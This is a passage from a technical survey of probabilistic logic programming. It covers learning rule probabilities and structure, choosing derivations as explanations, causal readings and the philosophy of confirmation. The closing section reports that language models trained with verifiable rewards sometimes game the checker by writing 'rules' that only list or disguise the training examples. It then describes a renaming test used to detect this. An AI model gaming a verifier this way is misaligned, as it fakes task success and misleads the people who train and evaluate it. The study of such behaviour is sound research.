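| Both | 0.06 | All |

The lower probability of `q` counts only the worlds in which every answer set contains `q`, which gives 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.2. The upper probability also counts the world in which one of the two answer sets contains `q`, which gives 0.44.

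The 2026 work adds preferences between answer sets and keeps only the best ones in each world. If the programmer adds a penalty for `nq`, the world with only `b` keeps just the answer set that contains `q`, and both limits become 0.44. The facts and their probabilities haven't changed, so the lower limit rises only because of the programmer's preference.

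## Learning probabilities and rules from uncertain examples

The probabilities in the programs so far came from a programmer or a database, but a learner can also estimate them from training examples. *Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming* distinguishes *parameter learning*, where the rules are given and the learner estimates only their probabilities, from *structure learning*, where the learner has to find both.

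### Coverage as a matter of degree

Without probabilities, a hypothesis H either covers an example or doesn't. *Towards Probabilistic Logic Program Synthesis* (De Raedt, 2015) uses an example about surfing to show how probabilities change this. Two rules allow surfing when an obstacle is absent and either the wind is suitable or the sun shines. If the background knowledge B contains the obstacle as a fact, H does not cover "surfing is possible today". If the obstacle instead has probability 0.2, suitable wind 0.7 and sunshine 0.6, and the rules are certain, B and H entail the example with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.704.

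So the success probability of an example e, written P(e), takes the place of coverage. The usual aim is to make the given labels as probable as possible, by maximising the *likelihood*:

L = (product of P(e) over the positive examples) × (product of 1 − P(e) over the negative examples)

L is zero if any positive example has no derivation or any negative example follows with certainty. L can be above zero even if H makes some positive examples improbable and some negative ones probable. If every probability has to be 0 or 1, L is 1 when H meets the standard condition of inductive logic programming and 0 otherwise.

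### What an example can contain

In the alarm program from Fierens and colleagues, a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and the neighbours may call. This program can illustrate three forms of training data.

Learning from entailment uses single statements such as "John called" as examples. These are easy to collect, but the learner has to work out whether a burglary or an earthquake caused the call.

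Learning from interpretations uses complete descriptions, so probabilities can be estimated by counting. If 10 of 100 descriptions include a burglary, its estimated probability is 0.1. But a complete description requires someone to observe everything, even who heard the alarm. LFI-ProbLog, built by Fierens and colleagues, therefore also accepts partial descriptions and estimates what they leave out.

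An example can also be a complete proof. For a grammar written as a stochastic logic program, the proof is a parsed sentence, which shows every clause that the derivation used. If 40 of the 100 nouns in the parsed sentences are "joe", the clause that produces "joe" gets probability 0.4. Linguists have built collections of parsed sentences, but in most subjects nobody has recorded the derivations.

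The label can also be a number. *SkILL* (Côrte-Real, Mantadelis and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Player A plays rock 10% of the time, paper 10% and scissors 80%. Player B plays rock 10% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 60%. The example is "A beats B", labelled with a frequency of 0.4. The correct rules predict 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.31, which is off by 0.09. A learner looks for rules that keep such differences small. SkILL found the three rules of the game from as few as ten observations of three simulated players, without a record of any single round.

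### Estimating the probabilities of known rules

Suppose the red-car rule has an unknown probability p:

```
p :: eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), red(C).
```

A rule that holds with probability p is short for a rule with an uncertain fact of probability p in its body. Suppose the rule is that a train with a red car goes east. Twenty trains have one red car each, and 16 of them go east. The likelihood is p¹⁶ × (1 − p)⁴, which is largest at p = 16/20 = 0.8. The labels are about 47 times as probable at this value as at p = 0.5.

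Listing the 16 eastbound trains as certain facts would give an even higher likelihood, 1. Choosing hypotheses by likelihood alone therefore favours listing the examples, so the learner still needs a language bias or a preference for short hypotheses.

Counting is no longer enough when two rules could explain why the same train goes east. Suppose a second rule makes trains with a short car go east with probability q. When a train with both kinds of car goes east, the data don't show which rule was responsible. The standard solution is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between two steps.

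The *expectation step* uses the current probabilities to estimate how often each rule fired, that is, how often its body was true and its uncertain fact held. Suppose both rules start with probability 0.5, and a train has one red car and one short car. The train goes east unless both rules fail, so it goes east with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it went east, each rule fired with probability 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.667. These probabilities sum to more than 1 because both rules may have fired. If the train went west, neither rule fired.

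The *maximisation step* divides the expected number of firings by the number of opportunities. For example, suppose the data are:

| Trains with | Number | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| A red car only | 10 | 6 |
| A short car only | 10 | 2 |
| One of each | 25 | 17 |

The red-car rule had 35 opportunities to fire. It certainly fired for the six eastbound trains in the first row and fired an expected 17 × 0.667 = 11.3 times in the last, so its new probability is 17.3 / 35, or about 0.495. The same calculation gives 13.3 / 35, or about 0.381, for the short-car rule. The next two rounds give 0.521 and 0.326, then 0.545 and 0.291. The estimates gradually approach 0.6 and 0.2, which match all three rows exactly.

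Fierens and colleagues tested EM on data generated from a known program about smoking among friends. They used 40 to 200 descriptions per experiment and hid up to 90% of the statements. The estimated probabilities approached the true values as the number of descriptions grew, but were less accurate when more statements were hidden. However, the learner was given the correct rules, which are rarely known for real data.

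### Learning the rules as well

In *Inducing Probabilistic Relational Rules from Probabilistic Examples*, De Raedt, Dries and colleagues describe ProbFOIL+, which extends the inductive learner FOIL to uncertain facts and examples. Like FOIL, it learns one rule at a time, adding conditions one by one, but it counts correct and incorrect predictions fractionally. If an example has a target probability of 0.6 and the learned rules predict 0.8, the example counts as 0.6 of a true positive, 0.2 of a false positive and 0.2 of a true negative.

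ProbFOIL+ also chooses each rule's probability during the search. Suppose H predicts 0.3 for an example without the new rule and would predict 0.8 if the rule were certain. If the target is 0.6, the rule's probability should be (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.6. Each example gives at most one such value. The best score always occurs at one of these values or at an end of the range, so the program only has to compare those.

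ProbFOIL+ aims to minimise the total absolute difference between predictions and targets. This suits targets that are probabilities, but it can give odd results for true-or-false labels. For the twenty trains with a red car, the total is 6.4 at p = 0.8 and 4 at p = 1, so minimising it favours a rule with probability 1.

De Raedt and colleagues tested the system on 10,567 sports facts from NELL, a program that extracts facts from web pages and gives each a probability. They compared it with an ordinary rule learner, which treated facts with a probability above 0.75 as true, and with a two-step method that fits probabilities to the ordinary learner's finished rules. The measure is precision, the share of the predictions that are correct:

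| Relation to predict | Ordinary rules | Two steps | ProbFOIL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete plays for team | 74.0% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| Athlete plays sport | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Team plays in league | 96.3% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Athlete plays in league | 81.0% | 82.0% | 96.9% |
| Team plays against team | 73.4% | 73.9% | 85.8% |

Adding probabilities only after the rules had been found improved precision by less than two points, so most of the gain came from using them during the search. De Raedt and colleagues caution that NELL's probabilities are very unevenly distributed and partly reflect manual checks.

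*Structure Learning of Probabilistic Logic Programs by Searching the Clause Space* (Bellodi and Riguzzi, 2013) introduced SLIPCOVER, which maximises the likelihood instead. It starts from bottom clauses, as Aleph does, and searches for promising rules by adding conditions and running EM on each candidate. It then adds these rules to a program one at a time, re-estimates all the probabilities, and keeps each rule only if the likelihood improves. On five datasets, it ranked examples better than Aleph and two Markov logic learners in most cases. However, each run of EM must compile the derivations into decision diagrams, which takes a lot of computation.

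LIFTCOVER avoids the diagrams by restricting the language. All learned rules must have the same head predicate, which may not appear in their bodies, and everything else in the program must be certain. Nguembang Fadja and Riguzzi, in *Lifted Discriminative Learning of Probabilistic Logic Programs*, illustrate this with two rules about who advises a student. Each joint publication with a professor is evidence of strength 0.4, and each course where the student assists the professor is evidence of strength 0.5. Harry and Ben have four joint publications and two such courses, so Ben advises Harry with probability

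1 − (1 − 0.4)⁴ × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.9676.

LIFTCOVER only needs to count how many times each rule applies, so it can estimate probabilities fast enough to put every rule it finds into one large program, estimate all the probabilities together and delete the rules whose probability is close to zero. Unlike Aleph, it doesn't remove positive examples once a rule covers them, because another rule may make them more probable. On 12 datasets, it found solutions of similar or better quality than SLIPCOVER in a fraction of the time. The tradeoff is that it cannot learn rules for intermediate concepts, such as the missing rule for `parent` in the family example.

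LIFTCOVER can keep too many rules and overfit the training data. In the 2026 doctoral thesis *Scalable, probabilistic, and explainable Machine Learning*, Gentili added a penalty for large probabilities and called the result LIFTCOVER+. The measure below is the area under the precision–recall curve. It is 1 if every positive example gets a higher probability than every negative one, and about equal to the proportion of positive examples if the ranking is random.

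| Dataset | Positives / negatives | Random ranking | LIFTCOVER | LIFTCOVER+ with EM | LIFTCOVER+ with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student advisers | 113 / 20,680 | 0.005 | 0.220 | 0.339 | 0.158 |
| Carcinogenic chemicals | 182 / 155 | 0.540 | 0.672 | 0.722 | 0.513 |
| Basketball results | 15 / 15 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.789 | 0.743 |
| Triazines (a drug-design task) | 20 / 20 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.463 | 0.617 |
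| Insurance (Sisyb) | 3,705 / 9,229 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Average of all 12 | | 0.390 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The EM column uses a penalty on the squares of the probabilities, which had the best average. With this penalty, LIFTCOVER+ has a small lead over the original LIFTCOVER, but the lead depends on the basketball data. Without those 30 examples, the averages would be 0.622 for LIFTCOVER+ and 0.635 for LIFTCOVER. No version did better than chance on the insurance data. Gentili found no clear link between a dataset's size and its difficulty, and suggests that the language bias may not suit some of the data.

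### What a derivation now supports

With the rule fitted at 0.8, B and H imply that each train is eastbound with probability 0.8. The derivation is the same for the 16 eastbound trains and the four westbound ones, so it no longer distinguishes positive examples from negative ones. The evidence for the rule is that 0.8 matches the share of eastbound trains in the whole set.

A rule can also predict frequencies accurately but be of little use for predicting any one case. Suppose 60 of 100 trains with a red car go east, and the learner gives the rule "a train with a red car goes east" a probability of 0.6. If future trains are similar, the rule will predict the number of eastbound trains well, but it only slightly favours east for any single train. A fact missing from the rule may still determine each train's direction. For example, the 100 trains might be 60 passenger trains, which always go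 east, and 40 freight trains, which always go west.

The number attached to a rule is also easy to misread. *Induction of Interpretable Possibilistic Logic Theories from Relational Data* (2017) explains that `0.5 :: a :- b` means that `a` has a probability of *at least* 0.5 when `b` is true, because other rules can add to it. In the example with two rules, the red-car rule has probability 0.6, but 23 of the 35 trains with a red car, or 66%, go east. This reading is only safe in programs without negation or circular rules. In others, a reader often can't interpret one rule without the rest.

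The choice of training examples also affects the probability attached to a rule. ProbFOIL+ learned a rule from NELL that an athlete plays for a team with probability 0.51 if both are in the same league. In a league of 30 teams, an athlete has about a 3% chance of playing for a team picked at random. De Raedt and colleagues had removed some of the negative examples to balance the data, and ProbFOIL+ chose the probability that scored best on the remaining examples. The rule may still help to rank candidates, but 0.51 is not a credible probability for a particular athlete and team.

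### When the fitted probabilities mislead

Sometimes the data don't determine two parameters separately. Suppose the only trains are the 25 with both a red car and a short car, 17 of which go east. Any p and q that give a combined probability of 17/25 = 0.68 fit equally well, including 0.6 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.68 and 0. If EM starts from 0.5 and 0.5, both rules end at 0.43. If it starts from 0.9 and 0.1, they end at 0.65 and 0.07. The resulting programs make the same predictions for these trains but differ in how much each rule contributes. Running EM from several starting points reveals the problem, because the runs reach the same likelihood with different probabilities. Adding trains with only one of the two features solves it.

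When the examples have no bearing on a fact, LFI-ProbLog learns a probability of 0 for it, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the fact is false.

EM can also get stuck at a result that may not be the best one, even though no round lowers the likelihood. Suppose that over two days, 50 trains go east both days and 50 go west both days. The program has two hidden types of train, each with its own probability of going east. If these probabilities start out equal, EM can't separate the types. It settles on 0.5 for both, which gives each train's pair of directions a probability of 0.25. That probability would be 0.5 if one type always went east and the other always went west. Because the result can depend on the starting point, LIFTCOVER runs EM from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

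Gentili suggests that local optima also explain the poor results of gradient descent in LIFTCOVER+. This is doubtful, because for a fixed set of rules in LIFTCOVER's restricted language, the log-likelihood is concave in the quantities −ln(1 − p), so every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global one. The added penalty or the small fixed step size is a more likely cause.

Finally, a probability can make up for a missing rule, as the 0.6 did for passenger and freight trains. Fierens and colleagues explicitly included such a probability when they classified university web pages. Their main rules derive a page's class from its words and from the pages it is linked to. Another rule lets a page belong to a class for no stated reason, with a probability that the program learns. A derivation that uses this rule doesn't explain why the page belongs to the class, but a high probability is a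 sign that the other rules leave much unexplained.

Without such a catch-all rule, the gap is harder to see. One test is to split the examples by a property that the rule does not mention. If B records which trains carry passengers, the split shows that all of those trains go east and none of the others do, although the rule predicts 60% for both groups. If B does not record this, the error may go unnoticed until the proportion of passenger trains changes. For example, if only 20 of 100 new trains with a red car carry passengers, the rule predicts that about 60 will go east, but only 20 do.

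## Choosing which derivation to show for an example

An example in a probabilistic program often has several derivations, and its success probability depends on all of them. But someone who asks why the example is true usually wants one reason or a short list.

### Derivations, worlds and settings

De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, compare the main options on a version of the alarm program. As before, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.7, so she calls with probability 0.196. John now hears it with probability 0.4. An explanation of Mary's call could be:

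- **The most probable derivation.** The derivation from the earthquake has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the one from the burglary has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07.
- **The most probable world in which Mary calls.** In this world there is an earthquake but no burglary, and Mary hears the alarm but John does not. Its probability is 0.0756.
- **The most probable setting of facts that the user has picked.** If the user picks burglary and earthquake, the answer is an earthquake without a burglary. The worlds with this setting in which Mary calls have a total probability of 0.126.
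- **A small set of derivations that carries most of the probability.** Here, the two derivations together carry all of it.

A complete world suits a user who needs a full scenario, such as the state of every part in a broken machine. As an explanation, it includes irrelevant facts. John's hearing, for example, has nothing to do with Mary's call, but the world still includes a value for it. Fierens and colleagues note that an irrelevant fact gets its more probable value. A reader can't tell from the world which facts mattered.

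The extra facts can even change the answer. Suppose the program also assigned each earthquake to one of four equally likely fault lines. Every world with an earthquake would split into four, and the most probable of these would have probability 0.0756 / 4 = 0.0189. The most probable world overall would then have a burglary and no earthquake, with probability 0.0336, although the earthquake is still the more likely cause of the alarm. Shimony's *Algorithms for Irrelevance-Based Partial MAPs* calls this kind of trouble the "overspecification problem" and proposes leaving irrelevant facts unassigned.

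Letting the user pick the facts also solves the problem, because the program adds up the probabilities of worlds that differ only in the other facts. An earthquake without a burglary has probability 0.126 with or without the fault lines. But the user has to know which facts matter, and the program has to compute a sum for every candidate setting of those facts. *MAP Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Bellodi, Alberti and colleagues, 2020) uses decision diagrams to find both the most probable world and the most probable setting. Its algorithm outperformed ProbLog's in many cases on several synthetic datasets.

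The most probable derivation contains only the facts it needs and shows the steps. It is usually much easier to compute than the success probability, because overlaps between derivations don't matter.

### Searching for the most probable derivation

A derivation's probability never increases as it grows, since each new uncertain clause multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. So if the program always extends the most probable unfinished derivation, the first one it completes is the most probable of all. This method, called *best-first search*, needs a lot of memory when there are many unfinished derivations, so Kimmig and colleagues use a threshold instead. As in the search for bounds, the threshold starts at 0.5, and the program halves it until a derivation can be completed without its probability falling below the threshold.

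In the program about related papers, `related(a, b)` has one derivation, which goes through paper c. It uses the second rule (0.8), `similar(a, c)` (0.8), the first rule (1.0) and `similar(c, b)` (0.7). The probability falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and then to 0.448, which is below the first search's threshold, so that search fails. The second search succeeds because its threshold is 0.25.

For `related(d, b)`, the first search finds the direct derivation, with probability 0.9. In *Probabilistic Inductive Querying Using ProbLog*, De Raedt, Kimmig and colleagues describe a version in which the program then raises the threshold to 0.9, so that it looks only for more probable derivations. The indirect derivation begins with a rule of probability 0.8, so the program drops it at the first step.

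### Generalising the derivation

Probabilistic explanation-based learning finds the most probable derivation of an example and generalises it in the same way as the cup derivation, stopping at operational predicates. If the example is `related(a, b)` and the only operational predicate is `similar`, the result is:

```
exp_related(X, Y) :- similar(X, Z), similar(Z, Y).
```

The new name in the head lets a user ask which pairs have this particular explanation. The derivation's probability of 0.448 is the product of two factors. The rules contribute 0.8, the probability that the program entails the new clause (with `related` as its head). The two similarities contribute 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is specific to papers a and b.

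For `related(d, b)`, the most probable derivation is the direct one, so the explanation is just `similar(X, Y)`.

A user may also want one explanation for several examples. The program then derives all of them in parallel, along with the general statement `related(X, Y)`, and takes a step only if it works for every example. For `related(a, b)` and `related(d, b)`, it first tries the rule that similar papers are related. It rejects this step because d is similar to b but a is not directly similar to b. It then tries the second rule, which works for both examples because a and d are both similar to c, and c is similar to b. The shared explanation is therefore the clause above.

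For `related(d, b)`, this explanation corresponds to the derivation with probability 0.336, although the direct derivation has probability 0.9. The shared explanation shows what the two examples have in common, and this may not be the best reason for believing either one.

The same clause also finds similar cases. Kimmig and colleagues rank the pairs it covers by the probability of their similarities:

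| Pair | Probability of the two similarities |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.56 |
| e and b | 0.49 |
| d and b | 0.42 |
| f and c | 0.40 |

Papers d and b rank third, although they have the highest success probability of the four pairs. The ranking measures how well a pair fits this explanation, and d and b are related mainly for another reason.

### The experiment on genes and diseases

Kimmig and colleagues tested the method on networks built from public biological databases. The nodes were entities such as genes, proteins and diseases, and each edge had a probability that its two nodes were related. One explanation the program found was that a gene is linked to a disease if the gene belongs to a group of evolutionarily related genes that the disease's entry refers to. Other explanations linked genes to diseases through proteins that interact, take part in the same biological pathway or occur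 in the same part of the cell.

To measure how well this worked, they used triplets of two genes and a disease. A triplet was positive if the databases linked both genes to the network's disease, and negative otherwise. The first Alzheimer's network had 122 nodes and 259 edges, with 182 positive and 2,254 negative triplets. Since the order of the two genes doesn't matter, the positive triplets gave 91 training examples. The program generalised the most probable derivation of each example and used the generalised derivation to rank all the triplets it covered.

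The 91 examples led to only 26 different explanations, and one explanation was the best for 12 examples. The first asthma network had 21 training examples, which led to three explanations. The table gives averages over the training examples:

| Learned from | Tested on | Positives among the top five | Share of positives among all triplets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | The same network | 3.95 | 46% |
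| Alzheimer's | A larger Alzheimer's network | 4.09 | 48% |
| Alzheimer's | Asthma | 0.44 | 2% |
| Asthma | The same network | 4.86 | 34% |
| Asthma | Alzheimer's | 4.86 | 23% |

Only about 7% of the triplets in the first Alzheimer's network are positive, so most of these rankings are far better than chance. The results on the training network are inflated because the triplets found include the training example itself.

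Explanations transferred well from asthma to Alzheimer's disease but badly from Alzheimer's to asthma. Of the 26 Alzheimer's explanations, 23 matched no triplets in the asthma networks, and one matched only negative triplets. The other two matched 30 and 16 positive triplets before the first negative one. So most failed because they described connections that the asthma networks lack, and very few made wrong predictions. The good result from asthma to Alzheimer's rests on three explanations, two of which the program had also learned from the Alzheimer's data.

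The negative labels are also uncertain. A gene is labeled negative if the databases recorded no link between it and the disease, but some of these genes may have links that had not been discovered. A highly ranked "negative" could therefore be the most interesting result for a biologist.

### When one derivation misleads

The best derivation can account for very little of the success probability. De Raedt and Kimmig give a program in which a person is popular if they have a famous friend, and each friend is famous with the same probability p. With m friends, the success probability is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If John has 20 friends and p is 0.1, the success probability of `popular(john)` is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.878, but each of its 20 independent derivations has a probability of only 0.1.

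A reader who sees only one derivation could wrongly conclude that John is probably not popular, or that the friend in the derivation is the reason he is popular. Even if we learn that John is popular, the probability that this friend is famous only rises to 0.1 / 0.878, or about 0.11.

Choosing the most probable world is no better. Twenty worlds tie for most probable, each with exactly one famous friend and a probability of about 0.015 given that John is popular.

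Showing more derivations raises their combined probability only slowly. Five give 0.41, and it takes 16 to get above 0.8. A better explanation here is the general rule with a count: John has 20 friends, and any of them could be famous. This works only because all the derivations have the same generalised explanation.

In other programs, a few derivations are enough. In the network with six edges from an earlier example, there are four routes from a to d:

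| Derivations shown | Probability of the last one alone | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.7956 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.8276 |
| 4 | 0.168 | 0.83096 |

The best derivation accounts for 87% of the success probability, and the best two together account for 96%. The second adds only 0.0756, because it shares an edge with the first and contributes only when the direct edge from a to c is missing.

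Because of such overlaps, the most probable derivations do not always make the best set. Suppose two routes share an edge with probability 0.9, then continue along separate edges with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7. A third, independent route has probability 0.5. The two most probable routes (0.72 and 0.63) have a combined probability of 0.846, while the first and third have 0.86. De Raedt and Kimmig mention a greedy method that handles this by repeatedly choosing the derivation that adds the most probability to the set. This also helps readers, because the chosen derivations tend to give different reasons.

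Any such set should come with both its combined probability and the success probability, so that the reader can see how much is missing.

Sometimes the statement to explain is itself a frequency, so deriving a single event can't explain it. Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2026), in *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework*, give the example of explaining why at least 20% of days in a town were both cold and rainy. In that town, days that were cold or rainy were twice as common as days that were both sunny and warm. Cold days were 1.5 times as common as warm ones, and sunny days were rarer than rainy ones. One possible explanation is that 40% of days were warm, 30% were sunny, and every sunny day was warm. Then 60% of days were cold, and 60% were cold or rainy, so every rainy day was also cold. Since more than 30% of days were rainy, more than 30% were both cold and rainy.

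### Likely derivations and causes

Even a derivation that is certain may not give the cause of its conclusion. In *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) point out that smokers are more likely to carry matches. Seeing someone's matches is therefore evidence that they smoke, but giving someone matches doesn't make them a smoker.

Suppose 30% of people smoke, 80% of smokers carry matches, and nobody else does. One program has a rule that runs from cause to effect:

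```
0.3 :: smokes.
0.8 :: habit.
matches :- smokes, habit.
```

Another has a rule that runs from effect to cause:

```
0.24 :: matches.
0.079 :: other_reason.
smokes :- matches.
smokes :- other_reason.
```

Apart from rounding, the two programs give the same probability to every combination of smoking and matches. Both imply that Anna smokes if she carries matches, but only the second has a derivation that leads from the matches to the smoking. That derivation gives a good reason to believe that Anna smokes, but it is a poor explanation of why she smokes.

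The two programs give different predictions about interventions. To predict what happens if we give someone matches, Rückschloß and Weitkämper delete the clauses for `matches` and add `matches` as a certain fact. The probability of smoking then stays at 0.3 in the first program but rises to 1 in the second.

They define causal explanations as "deductions that respect the causal order". They also prove that *stratified* ProbLog programs, a large class in which no statement depends on itself through a negation, can be read causally under the standard semantics. In such a program, adding rules about effects never changes the probabilities of their causes, and an intervention affects only statements further along the chain of rules.

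The program that derives smoking from matches is stratified too, so the theorem doesn't show that a program's rules point in the right direction. The direction has to be established from knowledge about the subject or from experiments. Learned rules need particular care, because observations alone give a learner no reason to prefer one of the two programs.

If a program is not stratified, its probabilities can be wrong even when every rule runs from cause to effect. In an example from the same paper, Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4. Each of them answers the door if they hear the bell and the other doesn't answer. If both hear it, there are two answer sets, and the standard semantics splits the probability equally between them, so Anna answers with probability 5/12.

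Now suppose that two children, Martina and Lukas, are at the door. If Anna answers, the children get a bar of chocolate, and one of them eats it. When both adults hear the bell, there are three answer sets: Kilian answers, Anna answers and Martina eats the chocolate, or Anna answers and Lukas eats it. If these sets are equally likely, Anna's probability of answering rises to 1/2. If Martina decides not to eat any chocolate, it falls back to 5/12, even though her decision cannot affect who opened the door. Rückschloß and Weitkämper propose a semantics that settles causes before effects, and it gives 5/12 in every case.

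Lee and Wang's weighted rules can fail in this way even in stratified programs. For example, adding a rule about an effect can lower the probability of its cause from 2/3 to 4/7.

### Presenting a derivation as a program

After choosing a derivation, a program still has to present it. Vidal (2022), in *Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, argues that an explanation should show the chain of inferences, omit irrelevant facts and be easy for non-experts to follow. Vidal calls the chain of inferences a "causal structure", but its steps need not run from cause to effect. Complete worlds include irrelevant facts and don't show the chain of inferences. Full proof trees, which may contain several proofs, are often too large for non-experts to follow easily.

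Vidal's solution is to turn each derivation into a small program. In one example, Bob is stressed with probability 0.8 and influences Carl with probability 0.3. People smoke if they are stressed or if a smoker influences them. The explanation of why Carl smokes could be:

```
0.8 :: stress(bob).
0.3 :: influences(bob, carl).
smokes(bob) :- stress(bob).
smokes(carl) :- influences(bob, carl), smokes(bob).
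```

The original program also has a fact about whether Ann is stressed, which the explanation leaves out. The most probable world in which Carl smokes would include it.

The user controls the level of detail by listing the *visible predicates*. If `smokes` is not on the list, the method merges the two rules into one:

```
smokes(carl) :- influences(bob, carl), stress(bob).
```

This is shorter, but it hides the claim that Bob smokes, which may be the easiest for a reader to check. So choosing visible predicates involves a trade-off like the one for operational predicates.

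The method guarantees that each explanation has the same probability as its derivation and contains no irrelevant facts. It also guarantees that all the explanations of a statement together give it its original success probability, so hiding steps doesn't change either probability.

Negation needs more work, because a reader has to see why something could *not* be derived. Vidal (2024), in *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, handles this by labelling proofs with the random choices they depend on. In one example, people are protected from infection if they wear a certain mask, or if they are vaccinated and not vulnerable. The mask has probability 0.3 and vaccination 0.8. People are young with probability 0.2, and those who are not young are vulnerable with probability 0.6. There are three ways to be protected:

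| Reason | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wears the mask | 0.3 |
| Is vaccinated, and the rule about vulnerability does not take effect | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Is vaccinated and young | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

The last two rows give different reasons why a person is not vulnerable. A derivation containing only "not vulnerable" would leave out this difference, and a list of choices alone would not show how they lead to protection, so Vidal combines the choices with the proof.

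### Naming invented predicates

Invented predicates with names such as `inv1` also make a derivation hard to read. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to suggest better names. Each model made three suggestions per predicate and then chose one. Four models then scored each name 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if too general and 0 if wrong. Fourteen people also scored most of the names.

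The models did well on familiar relations. All seven found a suitable name for a predicate that meant "coauthors", and three of them named every predicate in a set of family rules. When Popper invented a predicate for a single step along a road, four of the six models in that test suggested names such as `direct_connection`. The models were small or are now outdated, so the failures may say little about current ones, but they show what can go wrong:

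- For a predicate that meant "is a divisor of", the judges preferred names that meant "is divisible by", which reverses the relation. The human judges chose correctly.
- For a predicate that meant "product", the judges preferred `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate`, which describes where the rule used the predicate instead of what it means.
- Some models changed the rules themselves, although Gentili and colleagues had asked only for names.
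- On 24 predicates from a chemistry dataset, Gentili and colleagues could not tell whether most of the names made sense, and concluded that an expert would have to decide.

The human judges made mistakes too. For one family predicate, eight of the 14 gave at least half a point to the incorrect name `ancestor`.

Renaming a predicate consistently doesn't affect whether a derivation is valid, so Prolog can't detect a misleading name. If the predicate for "divides" were named "divisible by", a correct derivation that 3 divides 12 would appear to prove that 3 is divisible by 12. Showing the predicate's definition next to its name lets a reader catch such errors, and tests with human readers can show whether they do.

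## Testing whether the derivations justify the learned concept

The standard condition on a learned hypothesis H is that H and the background knowledge B together entail every positive example and no negative one. A learner can meet this condition by using a list of the positive examples as H, since every statement entails itself, but it then learns nothing about the concept. The derivation of `eastbound(train0)` from such a list is a single line that repeats the conclusion.

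The same difficulty arises in *hypothetico-deductivism*, a theory of evidence in the philosophy of science. In its simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis and some background assumptions together entail the evidence, but the assumptions alone do not. Inductive logic programming requires the same relationship between H and the positive examples, so the classic objections to the theory also apply to learned rules.

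### Why deriving the examples is not enough

One objection is the *tacking problem*. Suppose a learner adds an unrelated clause to the red-car rule:

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
edible(X) :- mushroom(X).
```

The derivation of `eastbound(train0)` still works, because adding a clause to a theory without negation never removes a derivation. By the simple definition, train 0 therefore confirms a hypothesis that includes the claim that all mushrooms are edible. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) call this a "free confirmational ride" for the added claim.

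The philosopher Theo Kuipers thought this was acceptable, since the evidence still doesn't confirm the added claim taken alone. The problem is also easy to see in a logic program, because the mushroom clause appears in no derivation. A clause about the concept itself can do more damage. If no train in the training examples has a green car, the learner could add "a train with a green car goes east" without changing any result on those examples. The program would then classify every future train with a green car as eastbound.

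Another objection is that, for almost any hypothesis and any evidence consistent with it, some background assumption lets us derive the evidence from the hypothesis. Let H be the rule that blue cars are heavy, and let B contain the rule that train 0 goes east if car 1 is heavy. Car 1 is blue, so B and H entail `eastbound(train0)`. They don't entail `eastbound(train1)`, and B alone entails neither. H therefore meets the standard condition, although it has nothing to do with directions. Someone who keeps adjusting B until the examples follow may end up with something similar, even though nobody would write this B by accident.

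Under the simple definition, evidence also doesn't support predictions. A million white swans confirm that all swans are white, but not that the next swan will be white, because that prediction entails nothing about the earlier swans. Likewise, the fact that a rule derives the direction of every known train is not by itself a reason to trust it on a new one.

A preference for short descriptions guards against lists when there are enough examples. It also removes the mushroom and green-car clauses, because they add length without helping to derive anything. But it doesn't distinguish "has a red car" from "has a short car" if the same trains have both. Which description is shortest also depends on the vocabulary. Philosophers invented the word "blite" for things that are black if examined before a certain date and white otherwise. If `blite` is a basic predicate, "all ravens are blite" is as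 short as "all ravens are black", and both fit every raven examined so far.

Negative examples remove rules that are too general. A single westbound train with a green car would refute the green-car clause. But negative examples can't remove a rule that just lists the positive examples, because it never covers a negative one.

### Language models that list the examples

Listing the examples is a practical problem for language models that write rules. Developers train many of these models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and training makes passing answers more likely. If the program only checks whether a rule gives the right labels, a list of the examples gets the same reward as a real rule. The program can't just compare the answer with the intended rule, because a correct rule can be written in many ways.

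Helff and colleagues looked for such lists in 1,000 train tasks from *SLR*, divided into 20 levels of difficulty. The models had to find a short rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, and each had one attempt per task. Some answers were open lists. In one task, GPT-5 mini just stated the facts from `eastbound(train0)` to `eastbound(train9)`. Others disguised the list as a rule, as GPT-5 did here:

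```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1) ; ... ; has_car(T, car10_1).
```

The semicolon means "or". Each car belongs to only one train, so naming the car identifies the train. This form is harder to notice because its derivations cite a fact from B and look like reasons.

To detect both forms, Helff and colleagues rename the objects in the background knowledge and the examples, but leave the model's hypothesis unchanged. Properties such as `red` keep their names. In the two-train example, the new background knowledge is:

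```
has_car(t1, c1).       has_car(t2, c2).
car_color(c1, red).    car_color(c2, blue).
```

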